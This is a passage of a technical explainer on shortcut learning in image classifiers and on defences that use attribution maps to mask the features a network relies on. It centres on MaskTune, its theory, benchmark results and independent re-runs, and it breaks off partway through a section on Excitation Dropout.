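# Corrupting the input features a network relies on during training, as a defence against shortcut learning

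## Shortcuts, attribution maps and the idea of hiding what a model relies on

A shortcut is an input feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but not under the conditions where the model will be used. Many papers call it a spurious feature. A core feature belongs to the task itself and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. Neural networks often learn the shortcut and neglect the core feature, so they do well on ordinary tests but badly in use.

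One family of defences changes the training inputs. An algorithm computes an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The algorithm uses the map to find the parts the network currently relies on, then hides or distorts them and leaves the label unchanged. The network can then lower its error only by using something else. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) is an early example of combining such maps with data corruption during training.

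### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual example of a shortcut, in which image classifiers recognise cows on grassland but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most training photographs of cows show grass, so a rule that detects grass gets most of them right. The rule also works on test photographs from the same source, so it is not exposed by in-distribution accuracy, which is measured on test data drawn like the training data. The failure appears in out-of-distribution accuracy, which is measured on test data drawn differently.

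"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with this layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the layout changed. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fit the training labels, and nothing in the data indicates that the network should use shape.

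*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that some shortcuts exist in the world and others come from the way people collect data. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, and more careful collection would remove it. Water would still appear in the backgrounds unless someone looked for unusual photographs, because waterbirds spend more time near water. Which feature counts as the shortcut also depends on the task, since the background would be the core feature for a model meant to classify habitats.

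### Why standard training takes the easy feature

Standard training minimises average loss on the unaltered training data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The loss depends only on how well the predictions fit the labels, so a network can reduce it by relying on shortcuts. That alone does not explain why networks learn shortcuts so often.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). The experiments used synthetic datasets of 3,200 training examples with two features. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other was equally or less predictive but was amplified in the input. When the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it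 was less predictive, and at one such setting (64-fold amplification, 85% predictivity) deeper networks showed a larger bias. Linear models showed nearly no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, showed the same pattern when the more available feature was a larger object in the picture. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than animals do, which may partly explain why networks rely on the background when classifying cows.

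*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result from synthetic experiments, in which the networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when every complex feature predicted the label better.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this can happen when a two-layer network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates weights using small batches of data. The label depends on whether two input coordinates differ (the XOR function), which a network can compute only by combining them. A third coordinate equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases. The weight on this third coordinate grows exponentially, and the network soon classifies the majority of examples, where the shortcut holds, by a wide margin. Those examples then contribute almost nothing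 to further updates, so learning slows while the core feature is still weak. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even though the amount of data would have been about enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

This suggests why hiding the shortcut could help. Removing it from an image also removes the wide margin, so the loss rises and the updates start to strengthen the remaining features.

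The theorem covers an extreme case, in which λ shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow larger. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network does learn XOR in the end, though it does not forget the shortcut. Other work also finds that the preference for easy features can shift:

- The amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression and predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulates, once the better fit pays for the extra complexity. A shortcut that matched every training label would leave no better fit to gain, however large the dataset.
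- So does the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an optimiser called Muon learned a digit and a spurious pixel at the same time. That helped when the pixel was bright. When it was faint, SGD did better, because the digit was then the dominant feature.
- Noise matters too. On coloured digits, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw networks pick up the colour early and the digit only later. Smaller training batches reduced the bias towards colour, while random noise added to the images increased it.

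The finding about image noise suggests that corrupting the input as a defence can make a shortcut more dominant if the corruption doesn't target particular features, perhaps because colour survives noise better than shape does.

### How attribution maps are computed

A network gives an input $x$, made up of parts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ such as pixels, a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. An attribution method assigns each part $x_i$ a number $R_i$, its contribution to that score.

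**Gradient times input** multiplies each part by the slope of the score with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the part were set to zero. Multiplying by the input can change which feature ranks first. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a linear model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, put the second investment first. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, so the first matters far more to this prediction. The method can miss a feature that matters because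 the slope can be zero there, for instance when a unit inside the network has switched off.

**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional image networks, takes its scores from the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The method averages the slope of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

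$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the original paper's networks, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A mask made from it will cover a patch of grass well but a thin line of text badly.

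**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $r_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. With $z_{ji}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of those contributions plus the unit's bias, the epsilon rule is:

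$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j^{(l+1)}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by something close to zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the method becomes equivalent to gradient times input as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. So two defences that use different attribution methods may hide nearly the same pixels.

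**LIME** does not look inside the model at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches, or a text into words, make many copies of the input with random subsets of these removed, and record the model's output $f(z)$ on each copy $z$. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

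Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches or words remain, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies at a small distance $D$ from the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches or words $g$ may use. The weights of $g$ are the attribution map. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

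The choice between these methods depends in large part on computing time. The first three need one forward pass and one full or partial backward pass per input. LIME took around ten minutes per image for a large network in 2016. At that rate, a single pass over a million images would take some nineteen years. In their survey of the field in *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note that methods that perturb the input measure the model's actual responses, while those based on gradients can be biased towards edges and textures. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, mention the more basic doubt that some maps look much the same after the model's parameters are randomised.

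### The common procedure

Most of the methods follow four steps.

1. Run the current model on a training input $x$ with label $y$ and compute the attribution map.
2. Threshold the map into a mask $M$ that is 0 at the salient parts, those with the highest scores, and 1 everywhere else.
3. Form the corrupted input, with a fill $s$ in place of the hidden parts:

$$\tilde{x} = M * x + (1-M) * s$$

4. Train the model on $\tilde{x}$ with the original label $y$.

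The multiplication is element by element. For example, suppose an "image" of four pixels, (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7), has attribution scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.3). Hiding the top quarter means setting $M$ = (0, 1, 1, 1), and with a fill of 0.5, the model trains on (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7). In *Relevance-driven Input Dropout*, Gururaj, Grüne and colleagues (2025) write the operation in this form for images and three-dimensional point clouds. Researchers already used nearly the same operation to grade attribution maps, replacing the top-ranked pixels step by step and measuring how fast the class probability drops.

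A designer then has five choices to make.

The attribution map must require little enough computation to be produced as often as the method needs it, and be fine-grained enough to separate the shortcut from its surroundings.

A mask that is too small leaves part of the shortcut visible, which may be enough for the network to predict the label, while one that is too large also hides the core feature. Nothing left in the picture then determines the label, so the network can fit it only by memorising.

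Hidden parts of an image are commonly filled with zeros, the dataset mean, a blurred copy of the image, or patches of another image. A flat grey block will never appear in the images the model is used on. Patches of another image look more natural, but they add their own features, possibly including a shortcut for a different class.

The designer can compute the attribution maps once from a trained model and then fine-tune it, or recompute them throughout training. Recomputing keeps the mask on whatever the model currently relies on. If the method succeeds, the model will eventually rely on the core feature, and the mask will start to hide it.

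Some methods mute the salient units of an internal layer instead of changing the input pixels. SGDrop, from *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), is one example. Gururaj and colleagues stress that information muted in one internal unit can still reach the output by another path, whereas information hidden in the input is lost. They argue that input masks should therefore be smaller, since muting half the units of a layer is normal but hiding half an image may leave too little to learn from.

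### A worked example

Suppose a task has two classes and two features, a shortcut and a core feature. The shortcut matches the label in 95% of training cases and 50% of test cases. The core feature matches the label in 90% of both training and test cases.

| The model relies on | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on the shifted test set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shortcut only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
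| the core feature only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, with subgroups defined by the combination of label and shortcut. A model that uses only the shortcut gets every case wrong where the shortcut disagrees with the label, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The 90% figure for the core feature holds if its errors are spread evenly across the groups.

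Standard training will make the model rely on the shortcut here even without any preference for easy features. If the two features err independently, a model that weighed both perfectly would follow the shortcut whenever they disagreed, because the shortcut's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the core feature's are 9 to 1. It would still score 95% and then 50%.

Hiding the shortcut in every training image leaves only the core feature, so the model learns it and scores 90% on both test sets. Accuracy falls by 5 points on in-distribution data and rises by 40 on shifted data. Someone who measured only in-distribution accuracy would conclude that the defence had done harm.

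The 40 points depend on three assumptions. The map has to find the shortcut, the core feature has to survive the mask, and the model has to stop responding to the shortcut when it reappears at test time. The last assumption fails if a network learns the core feature from masked images but keeps its old response to the shortcut and follows it wherever it is visible. Accuracy on the shifted test set would then still be 50%. LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary finding that networks do not forget the shortcut suggests this could happen, especially with methods that start from an already trained model.

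### The test sets

In real data nobody knows the two percentages in advance, so researchers use test sets that weaken or reverse a suspected shortcut. Several are based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds; in training, the background usually matches the bird |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces; the usual task is hair colour, with gender as the shortcut |
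| ImageNet-9 | Nine broad ImageNet classes, in versions with the background removed or swapped |
| PACS | The same classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches; models train on three styles and face the fourth |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that several strong models consistently misclassified |
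| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet classes |

A separate set, ImageNet-S, contains ImageNet images with object outlines, so researchers can check whether an attribution map falls on the object. Some papers also use the name "ImageNet-S" for the sketches.

These datasets give different kinds of evidence. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut is known and labelled for every image, so worst-group accuracy measures reliance on it quite directly. ImageNet-9 isolates the background. A gain on PACS, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch shows that a model is more accurate on a new style, but not necessarily that it relies less on a shortcut. Results on ImageNet-A are the hardest to interpret because its images are difficult for many reasons.

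### Why a random-mask control is needed

Hiding random parts of the training data helped long before anyone chose which parts to hide. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle of random size, shape and position, typically in half of the training images. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, so that units do not come to depend on one another. Both are standard protections against overfitting, and neither uses an attribution map.

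Gururaj and colleagues argue that random masks can miss the feature that causes the problem, since they are as likely to land on something the model ignores. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the shortcut is a small logo and the mask is a rectangle covering a tenth of the image. The rectangle covers the logo about one time in ten, so if half of the images are masked, the logo disappears from about 5% of all images and remains as useful as before in the other 95%. If the shortcut is the whole background, a rectangle of that size never removes it, whether it is placed randomly or targeted.

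Random masks can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as more variety in the training data. Comparing attribution-guided masking only with standard training therefore mixes the effect of hiding part of the input with the effect of choosing which part to hide. Suppose standard training scores 50% on a shifted test set, random masks 56% and guided masks 60%. A paper that left out the random masks would report a ten-point gain for its attribution method, although using the attribution map to choose what to hide added only four points.

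The control must hide the same area with the same fill, in the same share of images and over the same number of training steps, and differ only in where the mask is placed. The mask must also keep its shape, because salient pixels tend to form clumps, while pixels chosen one by one at random are scattered, and a network can often fill in scattered gaps from their neighbours. A fair control therefore moves the clump to a random place.

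## MaskTune: one round of fine-tuning on masked images

MaskTune applies the common procedure once, to a network that has already finished training. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (*MaskTune*, 2022) designed it for cases where nobody has identified the shortcut. It needs no object outlines or subgroup labels.

### The procedure

1. Train the network in the standard way to the end.
2. For each training image, compute an attribution map with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The map is for the class that the network scores highest, whether or not that class is correct.
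3. Set the pixels to zero wherever the map is more than two standard deviations above its own mean for that image.
4. Fine-tune the same network on the masked images, with their original labels, for one epoch (one pass through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stays small. The rate at which standard training ended is a suitable choice.

The fill is therefore zero. For an image whose map $A_i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the mask is

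$$M_i = \mathbb{1}\left[A_i \le \mu_i + 2\sigma_i\right]$$

Using the predicted class rather than the correct one matters for images that the network misclassifies. If the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, a map for the predicted class shows what led to the mistake, which may be the trees, and the mask hides it. A map for the correct class would show the network's evidence for "waterbird", and the mask would hide that instead.

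Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried thresholds from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i + 3\sigma_i$. The two lowest removed a large part of the image and the highest removed very little, so they chose $\mu_i + 2\sigma_i$ as the best general option. They used xGradCAM because it is fast and produces relatively dense maps.

The threshold also limits the size of the mask. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. With $k = 2$, the mask can cover at most a fifth of the image, so if the background fills the picture, most of it stays visible.

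Fine-tuning for more than one epoch, or at a large learning rate, made the networks forget the useful features they had learned in standard training. The fine-tuning set contains only masked images, so training on it gives the network no incentive to keep responding to the hidden features, some of which may be core features. Fine-tuning for one epoch at a small learning rate is a compromise, meant to add new features while keeping the old ones. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting broader set of features may include spurious ones, but they expect a model with more features to perform better when some are missing at test time.

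### What Proposition 1 proves

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support the method with a short theoretical argument. Let $\mathcal{C}(m)$ measure the complexity of a model $m$, and suppose that training always finds the least complex model with zero loss on the training data. Call the model before fine-tuning $m^{\text{initial}}$ and the model after it $m^{\text{final}}$. Proposition 1 states that if both fit the training data with zero loss, then

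$$\mathcal{C}(m^{\text{final}}) \ge \mathcal{C}(m^{\text{initial}})$$

The proof relies on the first round of training always returning the least complex model in its family that fits the data. Both $m^{\text{initial}}$ and $m^{\text{final}}$ belong to that family and fit the data, and the first round returned $m^{\text{initial}}$, so $m^{\text{final}}$ cannot be simpler.

This is much weaker than the defence needs. The inequality allows the two models to be equally complex. If the second model is more complex, the extra complexity could come from a core feature, but it could equally come from another shortcut or from memorised details of individual images. With the grass masked, a network might learn the shape of the cow or the look of a fence.

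The proof also does not use the mask. The inequality holds for any second model that fits the same data, including one fine-tuned on randomly masked images, so it gives no reason to choose the mask with an attribution map. And one epoch on masked images does not guarantee that the final model still has zero loss on the training set. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether MaskTune leads networks to core features.

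### Abstaining when the two models disagree

MaskTune produces two models, the original and the fine-tuned one, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use both for selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a cautious system would answer "cow" only when both the animal and the grass are present. The original model may rely on the grass and the fine-tuned one on the animal, so the system can answer when they agree and abstain otherwise.

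In practice, the system uses a softer rule, multiplying the two models' probabilities for a class and answering only if the product exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The designer sets $\gamma$ on validation data to reach a chosen coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer.

Proposition 2 analyses the strict version of the rule for linear regression with more features than training examples. In that setting many models fit the data perfectly, and training is assumed to return the one with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm solution). Let the vector $S$ hold the values of the masked feature across the training examples, the matrix $Z$ the values of all the other features, and $Y$ the targets. The model that sees everything gives the masked feature some weight $\hat{w}$ and the others the weights

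$$\theta^{+s} = Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}(Y - S\hat{w})$$

The model trained without the masked feature has the weights

$$\theta^{-s} = Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}Y$$

For a new input with masked feature $s$ and other features $z$, the two predictions are equal when $(\theta^{-s})^\top z = (\theta^{+s})^\top z + \hat{w}s$. The terms in $Y$ cancel, and dividing by $\hat{w}$, which is not zero if the first model uses the feature at all, leaves

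$$s = \left(Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}S\right)^\top z$$

The right-hand side is the best guess at $s$ from the other features, based on the relation that held in training. So the models agree exactly when that relation still holds.

Suppose there is one training example, with cow $z = 1$, grass $s = 1$ and target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 for each feature. A second model, fitted with the grass masked, gives the cow a weight of 1. Both models output 1 for a cow on grass. For a cow on sand, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1. For an empty meadow, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. The system abstains in these last two cases because the outputs differ.

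The two models can still agree on a wrong answer. If the fine-tuned model has moved from relying on grass to relying on some other feature of meadows, both models will classify an empty meadow as a cow.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested the softer rule on three standard image datasets against four other methods of abstaining. When the methods had to answer every input, the pair had the lowest error on all three datasets, for example 8.96% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) against 9.58% for the next best method. At 95% coverage, the pair had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 and was about level with the best other method on the other two. At 90% coverage, another method had lower error on two of the three. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these results are little evidence about shortcuts. Combining two networks often lowers error, and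 the comparison did not include a pair made with random masks.

### Blue squares on handwritten digits

The clearest evidence that the map matters comes from an experiment with a planted shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues divided the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the training set, they put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. They used one test set with no squares and another with a square on every high digit and none on the low ones. A model that relied only on the square would get every image in the second set wrong.

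MaskTune scored 98.3% on the reversed set and 98.5% on the set without squares, while the random-mask control scored 59.1% and 91.0%. The square indicated the wrong class in half of the reversed images, and its absence did in the other half, so MaskTune's score on that set shows that the fine-tuned network did not go back to the shortcut when it reappeared.

The control was not closely matched to MaskTune. It hid a square window with a side between 2 pixels and half the width of the image, whereas MaskTune's masks followed the map. A random window is also especially unlikely to cover the corner. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so the largest window has 225 possible positions inside the image, and only one of them covers the extreme corner. The 39-point gap shows how much aiming the masks can help when the shortcut is small, separate from the object and rarely covered by random masks.

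A second version of the experiment planted two coloured patches. One round of MaskTune then reached only 24.7% on the reversed test set, which is well below the 50% of a coin toss, so the network was still following a shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried repeating the procedure in two ways:

| Rounds of masking | New masks added to the old ones | New masks on the original images |
|---|---|---|
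| 1 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 24.9% |

Accumulating the masks across rounds worked because the first patch stayed hidden while the network unlearned the second. When each round started again from the original images, hiding one patch exposed the other. The number of shortcuts in real data is unknown, so Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest monitoring training accuracy and stopping once the network can no longer fit the masked images, but by then the masks may also cover core features. The researchers used a single round in their other experiments to save computing time.

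### Results on photographs

In the CelebA training set, 1,387 of the 162,770 images (0.85%) show blond men. MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for standard training and 55.0% for DivDis, the next-best method that used no group labels. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. Several methods that used group labels only to choose their settings did slightly better than MaskTune on the worst group, scoring up to 83.2%.

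The gain on Waterbirds was much smaller, and problems in the dataset complicate the comparison. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some images contained two kinds of bird, because the photograph used as the background already had a bird in it. They also found landbirds labelled "waterbird". After they removed the two-bird images and corrected the labels, standard training scored 80.8% on the worst group, compared with 60% in the paper that introduced the dataset. MaskTune then raised worst-group accuracy to 86.4%, a much smaller gain than the difference between the two baselines, while average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%.

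*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) confirms the labelling error, which affects three species. The error was large enough that two robust methods in that paper unexpectedly scored higher after a deliberate shift in the mix of species than on the original test set.

The next table compares MaskTune with standard training and with CIM on ImageNet-9. CIM, an earlier method with the same first author, alters the input images using a measure of perceptual similarity.

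| Test images | Standard training | MaskTune | CIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Object on another background from the same class | 89.8% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
| Object only, background removed | 85.6% | 88.1% | not reported |

MaskTune improved on standard training in all three altered sets and lost 0.7 points on the original images. On random backgrounds, the hardest test of a background shortcut, CIM did better than MaskTune by 2.5 points. A network trained with computer-generated counterfactual images also did better, at 80.1%. When a random background replaces one from the right class, accuracy drops by 14.2 points for standard training, 12.5 for MaskTune and 8.7 for CIM. By this measure, MaskTune reduced the reliance on backgrounds only slightly, which fits the limit on how much of a background its masks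 can hide.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also ran the method on the full ImageNet, to see whether it does harm when no particular shortcut is known. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2%. Some classes improved greatly, so others must have got worse. Accuracy on "projectile, missile" rose from 25% to 80%, but ImageNet also has a separate "missile" class, and part of that gain may come from answers shifting between the two nearly identical labels.

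### A random-mask control on Waterbirds

None of those results on photographs came with a random-mask control. A later paper by some of the same researchers supplies one. Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023), in *TExplain*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, a different type of image network, on Waterbirds:

| | Standard training | Random masks | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported worst group | 89.8% ± 8.1 | 91.7% ± 2.5 | 95.2% ± 5.3 |
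| Lowest-scoring subgroup | 89.5% ± 5.4 | 90.1% ± 2.8 | 93.6% ± 5.1 |
| Average accuracy | 96.3% ± 2.1 | 96.6% ± 0.9 | 97.1% ± 0.7 |

The paper's "worst group" seems to be one fixed subgroup, since another subgroup has a lower mean in every column. In either row, random masks gave part of the gain, and using the map to place the masks added about 3.5 points. The figures are averages over three runs, and the spread between runs is larger than that difference, so this is weak evidence that the map helps on real photographs. It also suggests a far smaller effect than the 39 points on the planted squares.

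In the same experiment, Taghanaki and colleagues tested whether every image needs a mask. They used a language model to turn the network's internal features into words, and selected the images whose most prominent word was not "bird". They masked the region that matched that word and fine-tuned on those images alone, about a quarter of the training set. They reported a worst-group accuracy of 95.6%, about the same as MaskTune with masks on every image.

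### How later papers report MaskTune

MaskTune became a common baseline, but most of its scores in later tables are copied from the original paper rather than replicated. For example, *ExMap* (2024), *DDB* (2025) and *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) all list 86.4% for Waterbirds and 78.0% for CelebA.

The copied Waterbirds figure is also misleading beside other papers' baselines. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured it on their corrected dataset, where standard training scored 80.8%. *ExMap* compares it with a baseline of 76.8%, and *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares it with one of 70.8%. A reader of those tables would think MaskTune gained about 10 or 16 points, but it gained 5.6 in the original experiment.

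Newer methods that use no group labels have higher reported scores. *ExMap*, which also relies on attribution maps, reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA without corrupting the input. It clusters the maps, treats the clusters as guesses at the subgroups, and retrains the network with those groups balanced.

### Independent re-runs

Two groups ran MaskTune themselves, with mixed results. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues obtained 79.4% on CelebA, close to the original result, though they balanced the classes in the training data. On MetaShift, a task of telling cats from dogs, MaskTune scored 66.3% on the worst group, compared with 61.3% for standard training, but its runs had a spread of 6.3 points.

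MaskTune lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8% on Dominoes, a dataset in which each image joins a photograph, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. This is surprising because the standard model's attribution fell mostly on the digit, as MaskTune assumes. On Waterbirds, where the MaskTune paper reported a gain, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found more attribution on the bird than on the background. Where the attribution falls therefore does not seem to be enough to predict whether the method will work. The drop on Dominoes may be partly due to the size of the mask, which hides at most a fifth of the image and so can leave much of the digit visible.

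Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report the least favourable results for MaskTune in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. They adapted the official code and tested how well the method works for a user who has no group labels at all. That user must still choose the masking threshold, and can only do so by average accuracy on validation data. Because this data normally contains the shortcut too, choosing by average accuracy favours a model that still uses it.

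The table gives worst-group accuracy. BAR (a dataset of human actions with typical backgrounds) and CUB (200 species of birds, with no known shortcut) have no group labels, so their figures are for the worst class. The last column is an estimate, based on the ratios in the paper, of what MaskTune could have reached if the user had known the best threshold for the test set.

| Dataset | Standard training | MaskTune, threshold chosen by validation accuracy | MaskTune, best threshold |
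|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 56.0% | 72.8% | 73% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 47.0% | 13.9% | about 27% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 35.7% | about 54% |
| CelebA (15% of the training data) | 34.8% | 37.0% | about 40% |
| BAR | 29.6% | 17.6% | about 42% |
| CUB | 16.7% | 10.0% | not reported |

When the threshold was chosen by validation accuracy, as it would be in practice, MaskTune did worse than standard training on four of the six datasets. On Waterbirds, it also did worse than if the threshold had been picked at random, which would have averaged 46.8%. The best threshold would have put MaskTune ahead of standard training on Waterbirds and BAR, so masking could help on these datasets, but choosing by validation accuracy did not find the thresholds that worked.

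These numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network (ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50), a fraction of CelebA and apparently the uncorrected Waterbirds labels. Their baselines are also much lower. They searched over thresholds, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues recommend $\mu_i + 2\sigma_i$ in general. On Waterbirds, their search selected $\mu_i$, the lowest threshold, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had found to remove too much of the image. A user who kept the recommended setting might have done better. Still, the re-run shows that the method's success depends on the threshold, which is hard to choose without the labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

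MaskTune can lower average accuracy, which matters if it is used as a precaution. On CUB, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 70.1%, a loss of 4.7 points, compared with 0.7 points on ImageNet.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot isolate

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that MaskTune may not remove a shortcut that consists of a faint change to every pixel. For example, a medical scanner or a camera may add an almost imperceptible tint to its images. If one hospital has both a particular scanner and sicker patients, the tint will predict the diagnosis. Because the tint covers the whole image, any mask that leaves part of the image visible also leaves the shortcut.

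A shortcut can also lie on the object itself. In the coloured-digit tasks, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so hiding one hides the other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the fall on the ten-class version to the loss of relevant features. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the colour also lies on the digit in the odd-or-even version, where MaskTune gained 17 points. The threshold chosen for the odd-or-even task was $\mu_i + 3\sigma_i$, which hides at most a tenth of the image.

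## Muting salient features inside the network: Representation Self-Challenging and SGDrop

MaskTune computes its masks once and applies them to the images. An older group of methods instead sets units inside the network to zero, choosing them again at every training step. After the network has processed an image up to a late layer, the algorithm finds the units in that layer that matter most for the correct class, sets them to zero, and trains the network on the rest. Related methods drop attention positions in language models.

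Muting features at a late layer rather than in the input saves computation, because the attribution map needs only a short backward pass. The choice of replacement value also matters less, because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit. Some units respond to a colour or texture wherever it appears, so muting them can weaken a shortcut that isn't confined to one region of the image.

However, Gururaj and colleagues point out that muted information can still reach the output through other units. A unit in a late convolutional layer takes input from a much larger area than the patch it sits above, so units above the cow also carry information about the grass around it. Several units may also respond to the same texture.

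Suppose the score for "cow" is $1.0\,g_1 + 0.8\,g_2 + 0.3\,s$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ respond to grass, $s$ responds to the animal's shape, and all three equal 1 on a typical image. Muting $g_1$ lowers the score from 2.1 to 1.1, and 0.8 of that 1.1 still comes from grass. The next update raises the weights on $g_2$ and $s by the same amount, so the network relies more on shape but also more on the second grass unit. Hiding the grass in the image would instead set both grass units to 0, and only the weight on shape would rise.

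### Excitation Dropout: muting by probability

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, changed ordinary dropout so that it removes relevant units more often. Their attribution method, Excitation Backprop, starts at the correct class and passes relevance down through the network. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its activation times its weight, and negative weights count as zero. The shares $e_i$ in a layer of $N$ units add up to 1. Unit $i$ then stays on with probability

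$$p_i = 1 - \frac{(1-P)(N-1)\,e_i}{\big((1-P)N-1\big)\,e_i + P}$$

where $P$ is the base probability of keeping a unit, usually 0.5. A unit with no relevance always stays on, a unit with all of it always goes, and a unit with an average share stays on with probability $P$. In a layer of ten units with $P = 0.5$, a unit with 30% of the relevance drops out 79% of the time, and a unit with 2% drops out about 16% of the time.

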